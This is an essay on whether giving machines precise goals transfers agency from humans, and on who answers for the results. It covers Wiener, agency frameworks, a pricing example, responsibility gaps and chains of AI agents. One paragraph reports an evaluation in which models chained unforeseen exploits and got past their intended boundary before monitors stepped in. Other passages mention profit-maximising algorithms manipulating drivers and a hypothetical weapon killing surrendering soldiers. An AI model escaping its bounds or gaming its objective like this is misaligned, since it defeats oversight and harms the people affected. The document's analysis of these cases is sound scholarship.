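# Transfer of agency from humans to machines that pursue precisely specified goals

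## What it means to hand a machine a goal

People have long given machines instructions to follow, but they increasingly specify a result and leave the steps to the machine. A passenger names a destination, for example, or a shopkeeper asks for more profit. A goal, or objective, here means a result that someone tells a machine to bring about or maximise, stated precisely enough to measure. The machine then makes decisions that a person used to make. People disagree about whether this really transfers agency to machines, and about who must answer for the results.

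*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is the classic statement of the problem. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His essay, published in *Science*, argued against the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces won and freedom to move. It periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to favour the play that had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

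Wiener argues that a machine does not have to be clever to cause trouble. If it works faster than people can follow, it may finish before anyone understands what it is doing, and the power to stop it is useless to someone who does not know that it needs stopping. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity is slow enough to stop, but it could still bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concludes that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started must make certain that the purpose they give it is the one they actually want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A rougher statement of the purpose may do if someone can watch the machine and correct it in time.

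### What counts as agency

Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, and it comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, breaks it into seven capacities. Chai and Railton credit a motion-sensitive light switch with hardly any agency, but see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room is an agent. The seven capacities apply to three other machines roughly as follows.

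| Capacity | Thermostat | Pricing program that learns | Present-day AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of the surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it | Room temperature | Stock, costs, past sales | Documents, web pages, results of its own earlier steps |
| Goal-directedness | A set temperature | A number to raise, such as profit | A task in ordinary language |
| Expectation: a value for each possible action | None | Expected profit at each price | Yes, if roughly, across many kinds of action |
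| Decision-making | On or off, by a fixed response | Picks the price with the best expected profit | Picks among tools and actions |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None | Little | Breaks a task into steps and checks progress |
| Learning from results | None | Updates its sales estimates | Yes within a task, though the underlying model may stay fixed |
| Autonomy: using the other six without outside control | Runs alone, with little to use | Wide, within the prices people allow | Depends on the permissions people give it |

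A pricing program that only applies a formula belongs near the thermostat's column. The last column describes AI agents, which the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. Such an agent usually consists of a language model with instructions, a memory and access to other software. In Chai and Railton's example, an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket might check the listings, read reviews, consider what the user has liked before and make the purchase, without a prompt for each step. For now, people still set most of the end goals, while the agent is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

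Not everyone would fill in the thermostat's column the same way. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes testing whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat would carry on as before if the heater worked differently, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. The same goes for a program that people train and then freeze. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that any verdict on a system's agency depends on prior choices, including where to draw its boundary and what counts as having a goal. Even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, fits the description "has the goal of 20 degrees". The argument is philosophical, without a formal proof,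 and it allows that some frames may be more useful than others. But it explains much of the disagreement about transfer, since a decision can seem to have passed from humans to a program when the boundary includes only the program, yet hardly to have moved when the boundary also includes its makers.

### Rules, examples and goals

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several ways to instruct a machine. A person can write rules, supply examples or set a goal. The paper treats ordinary language as a further way, though a sentence typed to an AI agent can state a rule or a goal equally well. In its die-roll experiments, people were far more willing to cheat by setting a goal than by writing a rule. How much agency a person hands over depends on how much the instruction leaves the machine to decide about sub-goals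 (intermediate results along the way), means, timing, and trade-offs between competing goods.

A rule leaves the machine almost nothing to decide. The rule's author specifies what to do in each case and, knowingly or not, settles the trade-offs in advance. The machine identifies the case and does what the rule says, without forming sub-goals. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a relevant criterion from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook: a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns for itself.

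When a person gives a machine a goal through examples, they show it past cases and the response to each, and a learning procedure fits a pattern to them. The person no longer states any trade-offs, but the examples contain many. If the examples are last year's prices, whoever set them weighed margin against sales each time, and the machine copies that balance along with the timing. It also extends the pattern to cases that no example covers, and the person who chose the examples may have no idea what it will do there.

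A machine given a goal has to work out nearly everything between the instruction and the result, including which intermediate results would help, which actions would produce them, when to act and what to sacrifice. The person still decides the end goal and any constraints. A precise objective also fixes how much the things it counts are worth relative to each other. If the objective is profit, a dollar saved on storage counts the same as a dollar earned from sales, and anything left out of the profit calculation counts for nothing.

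Giving a machine a goal saves people from having to specify its every action. As Chai and Railton point out, a taxi passenger who had to specify every turn and every touch of the brake would be better off driving. A driverless car also has no time to consult anyone in the half-second before a collision. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define an agent's autonomy as its capacity to act without external direction or control. At the bottom of their scale, a system can act only as dictated by its principal, the person or organisation for whom it does the task. Vague instructions also move a system up the scale. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that under-specified instructions give agents more discretion over how they do a task, whether or not the user meant to give it.

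Unlike a rule, a goal gives a machine some authority as well as work to carry out. Many users do not mean to give an AI a goal. The professionals in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) wrote step-by-step instructions for an AI where they would have briefed a human colleague more loosely, and one assumed that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead". Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) likewise judged separately how much work an AI should carry out and where authority over consequential decisions should remain.

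### A shop with 200 products

A shop that reprices 200 products every hour, day and night, makes 200 × 24 × 365 = 1,752,000 price decisions a year. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 4,870 hours, more than two full-time jobs.

Suppose the owner writes a rule that sets each price 50% above what the shop paid for the product. An electric heater that cost the shop $20 sells for $30 in both July and January. The owner has decided what the margin is, that it is the same for every product, and, perhaps without noticing, that the weather makes no difference. The program only multiplies, so the owner could work out any of the 1,752,000 prices in advance with a pocket calculator.

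Now the owner deletes the rule and types "maximise profit". The program needs a formula for that, and for the heater it might be

profit per week = (*p* − 20) × *q*(*p*)

where *p* is the price and *q*(*p*) is the number of heaters it expects to sell in a week at that price. From past sales it estimates *q*(*p*) = 100 − 2*p*. The best price is then $35, which brings 30 sales and $450, against 40 sales and $400 at the old price. A cold spell arrives, the estimate rises to 120 − 2*p*, and the best price becomes $40. The shop sells 40 heaters and makes $800. At $30 it would have sold 60 and made $600.

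So in the coldest week of the winter the shop earns an extra $200 and twenty fewer customers go home with a heater. The owner might well have agreed to that trade-off, as plenty of shopkeepers would, but was never asked. The program also chose the timing and at least one sub-goal. It can estimate *q*(*p*) only by seeing how sales respond to different prices, which gives it a reason to vary prices on real customers in order to learn. Chai and Railton remark that acting is always a form of experiment. This program can only change prices, but if it could also order stock or write to suppliers, the same two-word goal would cover far more actions. Köbis and colleagues note that ride-sharing algorithms with the task of maximising profit urged drivers to relocate in order to create surge pricing artificially.

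Some of the choices have gone to other people. The goal "maximise profit" does not specify a period, and the best price for this week may drive customers away by spring. Weekly profit is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, and it was probably chosen by the developer, the firm that built the software. The shop is only the deployer, the business that uses the software.

The two cases differ because the owner could have foreseen the $30 price, but could have foreseen the $40 price only by redoing the program's work. This is true even though the program's answer isn't random, since the same code with the same data will produce $40 every time. The number of decisions doesn't distinguish the cases, because in both, one instruction from the owner leads to 1,752,000 prices.

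The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes most company systems as hybrids of fixed rules and some autonomy. If the shop's owner adds "and never charge more than $36 for a heater", the owner takes back the cold-week decision. The owner could also rely on oversight, in which a person reviews the machine's actions and can correct or stop them. IMDA's levels of oversight range from a human who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit afterwards. A person could not approve all 4,800 prices a day, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

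### Who answers for the price

Suppose a local newspaper reports the $40 heaters. The report raises questions of responsibility, accountability and liability, which ordinary speech tends to confuse. People are responsible for an outcome if others can fairly credit or blame them for it. They are accountable if they have to explain it to others and bear the consequences, and liable if they have a legal duty to pay for a harm or take punishment for it. The shop's owner is accountable straight away, since customers will ask the owner about the price and the shop will lose trade. If the law there caps price rises in an emergency, the owner may also be liable for a fine, even without having known about the price. Responsibility is harder to assign because the owner chose the goal and the developer chose the proxy, but neither chose the $40 price.

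These duties do not always transfer together when someone delegates a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegating well. That is a fair description of handing a job to a competent colleague, but it is doubtful for a program. A human operator takes care partly because a mistake will have consequences for that operator later. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that with an autonomous system, the response happens around the system and accountability moves away from the process that selected the action. The pricing program, for example, has the authority to charge $40 but faces no consequences if that price is a mistake.

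Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, would hold the shop answerable for the program as long as the program acts under the shop's mandate, a revocable authorisation to act on its behalf. This would be so even if a software vendor runs the program and can also shut it down. Complaints should therefore go to the shop, but that does not show that blaming the shop is fair.

Wiener's critics thought the answer was obvious. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In the main part of the reply, reproduced by Today in Science History, he argued that any "intentions" a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) was still objecting to people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

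There are four main views. Samuel and those who agree with him hold that whoever sets the goal is still the agent, and that the machine merely carries out that person's choices. Others hold that some harms now fall into a responsibility gap, where someone should be responsible but no one fairly can be. A third group would hold the machine itself responsible, much as the law holds a company responsible separately from its staff. A fourth sees the transfer as a matter of degree, so the question is how much to hand over and which decisions people should keep.

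## The view that whoever sets the goal is still the agent

Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions are really its programmer's still has defenders, including some who write about machines that learn. On their view, the owner of the repricing shop has delegated a lot of arithmetic to the machine but has not transferred any agency to it.

The everyday version of this view is that AI is a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends it against the historian Yuval Harari, who said in a television interview that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan reserves agency for beings that act with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on what they do, and holds that current machines cannot do these things. That is doubtful for forethought, since present-day AI agents plan their steps and check their progress. The argument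 would also fail if later machines gained the abilities it says they lack. Other defenders base their case on where a machine's goals come from, which does not depend on how capable the machine is.

### Whose goals they are

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* begins by distinguishing two senses in which engineers use the word "autonomy". In the weaker sense, a machine runs without anyone intervening, as a chatbot with a fixed list of replies does. In the stronger sense, it pursues goals in changing surroundings and may even set some. Popa notes that the engineering literature does not specify whose goals these are, and argues that they are always human. An animal's goals, such as survival and reproduction, come from its biology, while a machine's come from a design that people drew up to solve their own problem. This would be true even of artificial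 life forms that could breed, whose offspring would exist because scientists had decided that breeding used fewer resources than building every generation.

Popa's main example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. It can pick up warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and when the signs are ambiguous it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise accordingly. The designers' goal of getting people to seek help explains this tendency more fully than the workings of the software can. The program may form sub-goals, but these serve the goals that people built into it. Popa also sees a practical advantage in explaining a system's behaviour by its designers' goals. Often nobody can follow the calculations inside a learning system, but people can compare its behaviour with its purpose if its makers are open about what that is.

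Popa allows that an AI system can have "minimal agency", which requires only that it be distinct from its surroundings and act in them by itself, according to a goal or norm. But because the system has no goals of its own, Popa holds that only people can be morally responsible for what it does. This claim about responsibility is compatible with some agency having moved from people to machines.

### Control through design

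Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, argue that a machine cannot do just anything in pursuit of its goal. If it could, the human origin of the goal would matter less. They imagine a program that buys shares in the best available company and finds two companies tied. Its designers could have it ask the user, or have it break the tie by a rule such as alphabetical order or a random number. The program with the tie-break rule is more autonomous because it chooses while running, without a person. It is also harder to predict, but mostly because people lack information, such as the state of the market or the exact moment the random-number generator started.

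The unpredictability also has limits. Designers decide what a machine can sense, which parts it can move and what operations its software contains. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may not know where it is, but can be confident that it isn't climbing the wall. Johnson and Verdicchio make a similar point about Microsoft's Twitter bot, which picked up racial slurs from users and repeated them. Only the content of its tweets was unpredictable, and it did not learn to do other things, such as use internet banking. They conclude that designers control the behaviour of such artefacts. They say that people who worry about uncontrollable machines suffer from "sociotechnical blindness", because these people overlook everyone who had to fund, build, launch and monitor the machine.

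Limits of this kind give rather weak control, because they prevent some unwanted actions but leave others possible. The limits have also loosened since 2017. An AI agent that can browse the web and write and run its own programs may well be able to reach a banking site. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves concede that when a robot pulls a trigger, the instruction to do so must be in its memory either because a programmer wrote it or because the robot acquired it through machine learning. In the second case, no designer chose the instruction, and perhaps no designer has ever seen it.

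### Delegated human agency

A more recent defence, Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), does not rely on the claim about control. It describes AI agents as delegated human agency. People define the objectives, constraints, success criteria and stopping conditions, and the system selects operations within that frame and may carry them out. For Fenoglio, agency in the sense that matters belongs only to participants in a social practice, who make commitments, give reasons when challenged and bear the consequences. A language model does none of this. When people act on its output, the consequences fall on whoever endorsed and deployed it.

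Fenoglio applies this view to an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026. During an evaluation, models with a narrow benchmark objective chained together exploits that nobody had foreseen and got past their intended boundary before human monitors intervened. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". The models optimised their goal by a route no one had specified, but people had set that goal and configured the permissions, and people contained the breach and answered for it. Fenoglio accepts that a fast machine can outrun human control while it operates, but denies that accountability therefore moves to the machine.

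This view is more careful than the argument from design, but it is almost impossible to test. Fenoglio says that no behaviour, however capable the machine, could show that it has the required standing, though future institutions might conceivably change that. Agency in the sense of a capacity to choose and act does not require that standing, so a reader can accept everything Fenoglio says about accountability and still conclude that a system that "selects operations" has some agency.

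In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) goes further and denies that machines act at all. Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory that runs whenever someone presses a start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise a substitute from other parts and finish a car that works but differs from the blueprint. Calderonio argues that the robots decided nothing, because they were executing a program that provided for adaptation from the beginning. Even a factory that could make any object would still need a person to name the object and press the button. Humans respond to triggers too, but a person can stay in bed when the alarm rings, while the factory has to run once the button is pressed.

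### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets the argument out in quite this form, and Popa would not accept all of it, but the case that only work changes hands comes to something like this:

1. People set a machine's goals, and any sub-goals it forms serve those goals.
2. Whatever the machine does, it does in pursuit of those goals and within limits that people set.
3. When something acts in pursuit of a goal that someone else set, the agent is whoever set the goal.
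4. So when a machine acts, the agent is the person who set its goal, and only the work has passed to the machine.

The first premise is a fair description of present machines, although "people" may cover several parties who want different things. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, points out that the relationship between a principal and an AI agent has a third party, the developer. The user's prompt sets the task, but the AI also works under the developer's safeguards and standing instructions. If whoever sets the goal is the agent, there may be two or more agents. Popa accepts this and would have designers, programmers, the doctors who judged the software suitable and the bodies that approved it share responsibility. The second premise is partly empirical, so experiments on how machines pursue their goals can count against it.

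The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which has the least support. A restaurant owner who wants a profit might hire a chef. The owner set the goal, but the chef chooses the menu, the suppliers and what to do when the fish does not arrive. Few people would say that the owner made those choices. A defender can reply that the chef took the job freely, has other goals in life and could quit, which is close to Calderonio's point about the alarm clock. This may be a good reason to treat chefs and programs differently, but the argument then depends on the machine's inability to refuse rather than on the human origin of its goals. Inability to refuse does not settle the matter either, since a conscript ordered to take a hill has little chance of refusing but still chooses the path.

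### Setting a goal is not choosing the acts

The main objection is that a goal does not specify which acts to take. The shop owner's goal, "maximise profit", ranked the heater's possible prices but did not set one. A fixed pricing rule can also change the price, for instance when the shop pays more for its stock, but the owner has then decided how the price should respond, which the owner never did for a cold spell.

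Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, quote Johnson and Verdicchio's statement about control in order to reject it. They call systems agentic on purpose, to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. On their account, four characteristics increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which it can reach a goal without anyone specifying how
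- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world with no person in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another or look far ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A person with a search engine types the queries, decides which papers are relevant and writes up the results. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so the user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, but also loses the ability to do so. Chan and colleagues distinguish this loss of control from the kind that bugs cause, so it can happen even when the developer has made no mistake. They also say that many factory robots lack agency, even though they run unattended for long periods, because the robots' actions affect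 only the intended product.

Calderonio replies that they treat the relation between a person and an AI system as delegation, but a delegate normally has to accept the task, and a program cannot accept or decline anything. On this view, pressing the button only activates the program. "Activation" may be the right word, but using it does not answer the objection that the person at the button did not pick the substitute part, whether they delegated to the factory or activated it.

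A better defence is that the owner has gained control. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand report the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people use autonomous technologies precisely to have more control. The shop's owner can now control profit more closely than any fixed markup would allow. But the owner gains this control over the result by giving up the choice of prices.

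Chan and colleagues insist that recognising agency in a machine shifts no moral responsibility onto it, and compare the case to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They would also examine company culture and economic incentives, not just individual developers. They worry that people who consider machine agency impossible will not notice when they are giving up their own. Chan and colleagues agree with Johnson and Verdicchio about who is responsible, but Johnson and Verdicchio can base this responsibility on the designers' control. Anyone who denies that control needs another reason to hold people responsible for acts they did not choose.

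### Answering for the release

The usual reason given for this view is that whoever sets the goal chose to start the process. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that putting a robot capable of harm into the world is a human act, and that those who release it are responsible for the consequences. They are replying to Andreas Matthias's claim that learning machines open a responsibility gap. In his example, a robot dog learns to save its battery by galloping, and runs into a small child. Johnson and Verdicchio respond that designers who gave the robot the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. Calderonio similarly argues that a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person could have left it switched off, and knew that such a weapon might make errors.

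Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is to blame for getting behind the wheel. With autonomous machines, the indirect blame falls on those who designed, built or permitted them. The reply works well for the robot dog, since it is easy to foresee that a galloping robot might hit a child.

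This view works less well when the people involved were careful. Suppose the developer of Popa's mental-health program tested it thoroughly. In trials it missed one serious relapse a year for every 10,000 users, fewer than doctors missed without it. It errs on the side of caution, and a psychiatrist approves it for each patient and sees the patient every month. One patient seems to improve, the program stops recommending help, and the patient falls badly ill before the next appointment. Popa discusses a simpler version of this case and concludes that the program needs better programming or training. That is sensible advice for the next version, but it does not show that anyone did wrong by releasing this one.

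If 50,000 people use the program, the developer can expect 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 such cases a year. The developer could therefore foresee that some patients would be harmed, although nobody could have predicted which ones. Calderonio holds that choosing to activate the system while knowing in general that it may err is enough for moral blame. This seems much too strict. By the same standard, the maker of a good vaccine would be to blame for every rare side effect, and the developer's careful trials would make no difference.

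Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a more plausible test. They compare the drunk driver with a sober one who crashes, without negligence, because the sun was in her eyes. She is not to blame, however terrible the result, because the risk of careful driving is morally acceptable. Those who make and permit machines likewise have a duty to keep the risk acceptable, and can be blamed if they fail. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks had already argued in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that some harms such machines cause are blameless. If the program's risk was acceptable, the patient's relapse is one of them.

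The developer might still owe the family an explanation, and perhaps money. One basis for this is the philosopher Trystan Goetze's idea of vicarious responsibility, which *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) summarises. One party can be responsible for another's behaviour when the two are so entangled that it is unclear where one's agency ends and the other's begins. Parents are strongly entangled with a misbehaving toddler, and citizens more weakly with a state that does wrong. A developer that built the program and can still alter it looks more like the parent. But the parent is responsible for the toddler's behaviour without having misbehaved. If developers are responsible for their programs in the same way, they can be accountable for an act without being the agent who chose it.

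## The view that some outcomes are left with no one to answer

The patient's relapse looks like an accident that happened despite everyone's care. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that machines that learn will increasingly cause harms for which no one is responsible, and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot deal with such harms.

### Control and foresight

Matthias starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. Most machines come with an operating manual that specifies what the machine will do, so the operator can control how it is used and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns the house down with an ordinary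 candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to judge the terrain ahead. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on facts it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that learns from traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait.

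Programmers used to write every line of a program and could, in principle, find every error. In a neural network, what the machine has learned lies in a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly. A system that goes on learning in use has to try things out, so some mistakes are part of how it works. The argument then runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
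2. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee or control.
3. So when it causes harm by acting in such a way, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.
4. People will go on using these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. So society faces a growing responsibility gap, and has to deal with it in its moral practice and its laws.

The claim about foresight is weaker than it looks. Like the developer of the mental-health program, a lift manufacturer can foresee that some failures will happen, though not which ones. Matthias rejects this answer, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. But nobody expects a guarantee from a careful driver either. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers, and this concession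 restores a good deal of responsibility.

It is also unclear whether the rover leaves a responsibility gap. Matthias describes another case, in which a technician steers a rover by remote control through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, society bears the cost, and Matthias sees no problem with that. A responsibility gap requires a harm for which someone *should* be responsible, and losing a rover does not clearly qualify in either case.

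### Autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives an example. An aircraft controlled by an AI deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI made no targeting error and had a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes.

The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commanding officer seems more reasonable, since an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But this weapon chooses its own targets,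 and Sparrow thinks the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Sparrow also rules out the machine, because nobody could punish it.

Sparrow and Matthias draw opposite conclusions from this. Matthias thinks people cannot do without learning machines and must adapt their practices. Sparrow argues that using such weapons is unethical because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, as a minimum of respect for the enemy. A rule that a human must approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects it not to last, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link to the human.

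The argument assumes that if a choice is really the weapon's own, nobody else can be responsible for it. This is doubtful, because one party's responsibility doesn't rule out another's. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, even though the killer freely chose to commit it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control and understand too little to be responsible themselves. Yet if a commander armed children, most people would blame the commander for the deaths that followed, even if the commander could not have predicted whom they would shoot. This leaves a narrower case, in which the weapon bombs surrendering soldiers even though long and honest testing gave the officer every reason to expect it to spare them.

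### When someone is at fault but nobody answers

Accountability can also fail when somebody has done wrong. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that make such failures likely in a society that depends on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

Nissenbaum calls one barrier "many hands," meaning that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose fault caused the harm. In the firm behind the shop's pricing program, one team may have chosen weekly profit as the proxy, another may have picked the sales data, and a third may have decided which version to release. They may all have started with a model that another company trained for general use.

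Another barrier is the belief that "bugs" are a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is to blame. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because some errors are unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. In 10,000 cases, it should make about 600 mistakes. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera, nobody checks whether the program can handle its pictures, and accuracy falls to 91%. The program now makes 900 mistakes, and about 300 of them are due to negligence. But a patient with a wrong result may have no way to show that it is one of the 300, and the developer can say that any single mistake was expected.

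People may also make the computer a scapegoat and stop looking for anyone else to hold responsible. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies own the software but deny responsibility for its harms in their terms of service.

These barriers call for different remedies from Matthias's gap. Better records might show who is to blame when the obstacle is many hands, but they would not in the cases Matthias describes, where it would be unfair to blame anyone. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through borrowed models as a solvable technical problem.

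Sometimes a person answers sincerely, but the answer doesn't help. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a public servant who uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post and leave her little time to do otherwise, and her training had not covered which posts it is unsuitable for. She can truthfully tell a rejected applicant why she relied on the ranking, but she doesn't understand how the software produced it. The applicant has no right to an explanation from the managers, whose choices led the public servant to rely on it. Loi and Spielkamp argue that many systems without computers raise the same difficulties.

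### Blame that falls on the operator

In other cases someone takes the blame, but it is the wrong person, or only one of several who deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a human operator who is blamed when a largely automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

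One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off the emergency pumps, because they thought there was too much water in the system. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Newspapers blamed the accident on "human error", meaning error by the operators.

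The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automatic system handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. News reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of control. Elish adds that regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of software, so if an accident results from how the pilot and autopilot interact, only the pilot can officially have failed.

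Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The operators could not have seen the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. Moral crumple zones are therefore most likely just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it. Elish's evidence is a handful of accidents and their press coverage, so it cannot establish how common moral crumple zones are. The operators and pilots who were blamed did make serious mistakes, and Elish objects to how much of the blame they received. An article on AIhub adds that operators also prevent many failures by correcting a system's errors, and that the AI then gets the credit for being reliable.

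### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias's "responsibility gap" covers only one of several problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | An avoidable crash involving an automated car, which no single person could have predicted or prevented |
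| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to each other | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | Contractors who could not or would not explain errors in software that allocated welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager who sincerely believes that a product's effect on privacy is not the manager's concern |

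Matthias is concerned with culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the culpability gap is older than learning machines, since companies and bureaucracies also do harm that no individual member could have prevented. AI increases the number of people involved and makes the process harder to understand. Unlike the other gaps, the active responsibility gap opens before anything goes wrong. If the shop's owner typed "maximise profit" without considering what the program would do in a cold spell, this gap existed in July, months before anyone paid $40 for a heater.

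Separating the gaps is useful because a measure that closes one may leave the others open. Software that explains its diagnoses would help the doctor talk to the patient, but would not by itself make anyone culpable for a wrong diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that when no one is culpable, people have less incentive to be careful and victims are less likely to be compensated. They cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that people who find no one to blame may look for a scapegoat, which may partly explain why operators become crumple zones.

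### When AI agents pass on the work

When machines delegate to other machines, more agents contribute to the outcome. Suppose the shop's owner asks an AI assistant to raise profits. The assistant gives the pricing to a second agent, which asks a third for a sales forecast, and the third copies customer records it has no right to use. The owner doesn't know that the third agent exists. If every agent divided its task among four others, there would be 64 agents at the third step down. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, because the user cannot reasonably check what happens at the far end.

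The paper also borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without questioning them. Current AI systems comply with any request that does not violate their safety rules or standing instructions. A slight misunderstanding at the top of a chain of agents can therefore travel all the way down, because each agent passes on a request that looks harmless by itself.

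Under the paper's general rule, liability follows the contracts. The owner can claim from the assistant's supplier, who can claim from the second agent's supplier, and so on. Each agent checks the next one's work and sends a signed report back up the chain, and none can excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. For long chains the paper adds "liability firebreaks", which are points fixed in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. With a firebreak before the forecast, the second agent would have to accept liability to the owner for whatever the third agent did, or go back to the owner, who could then ask where the data would come from.

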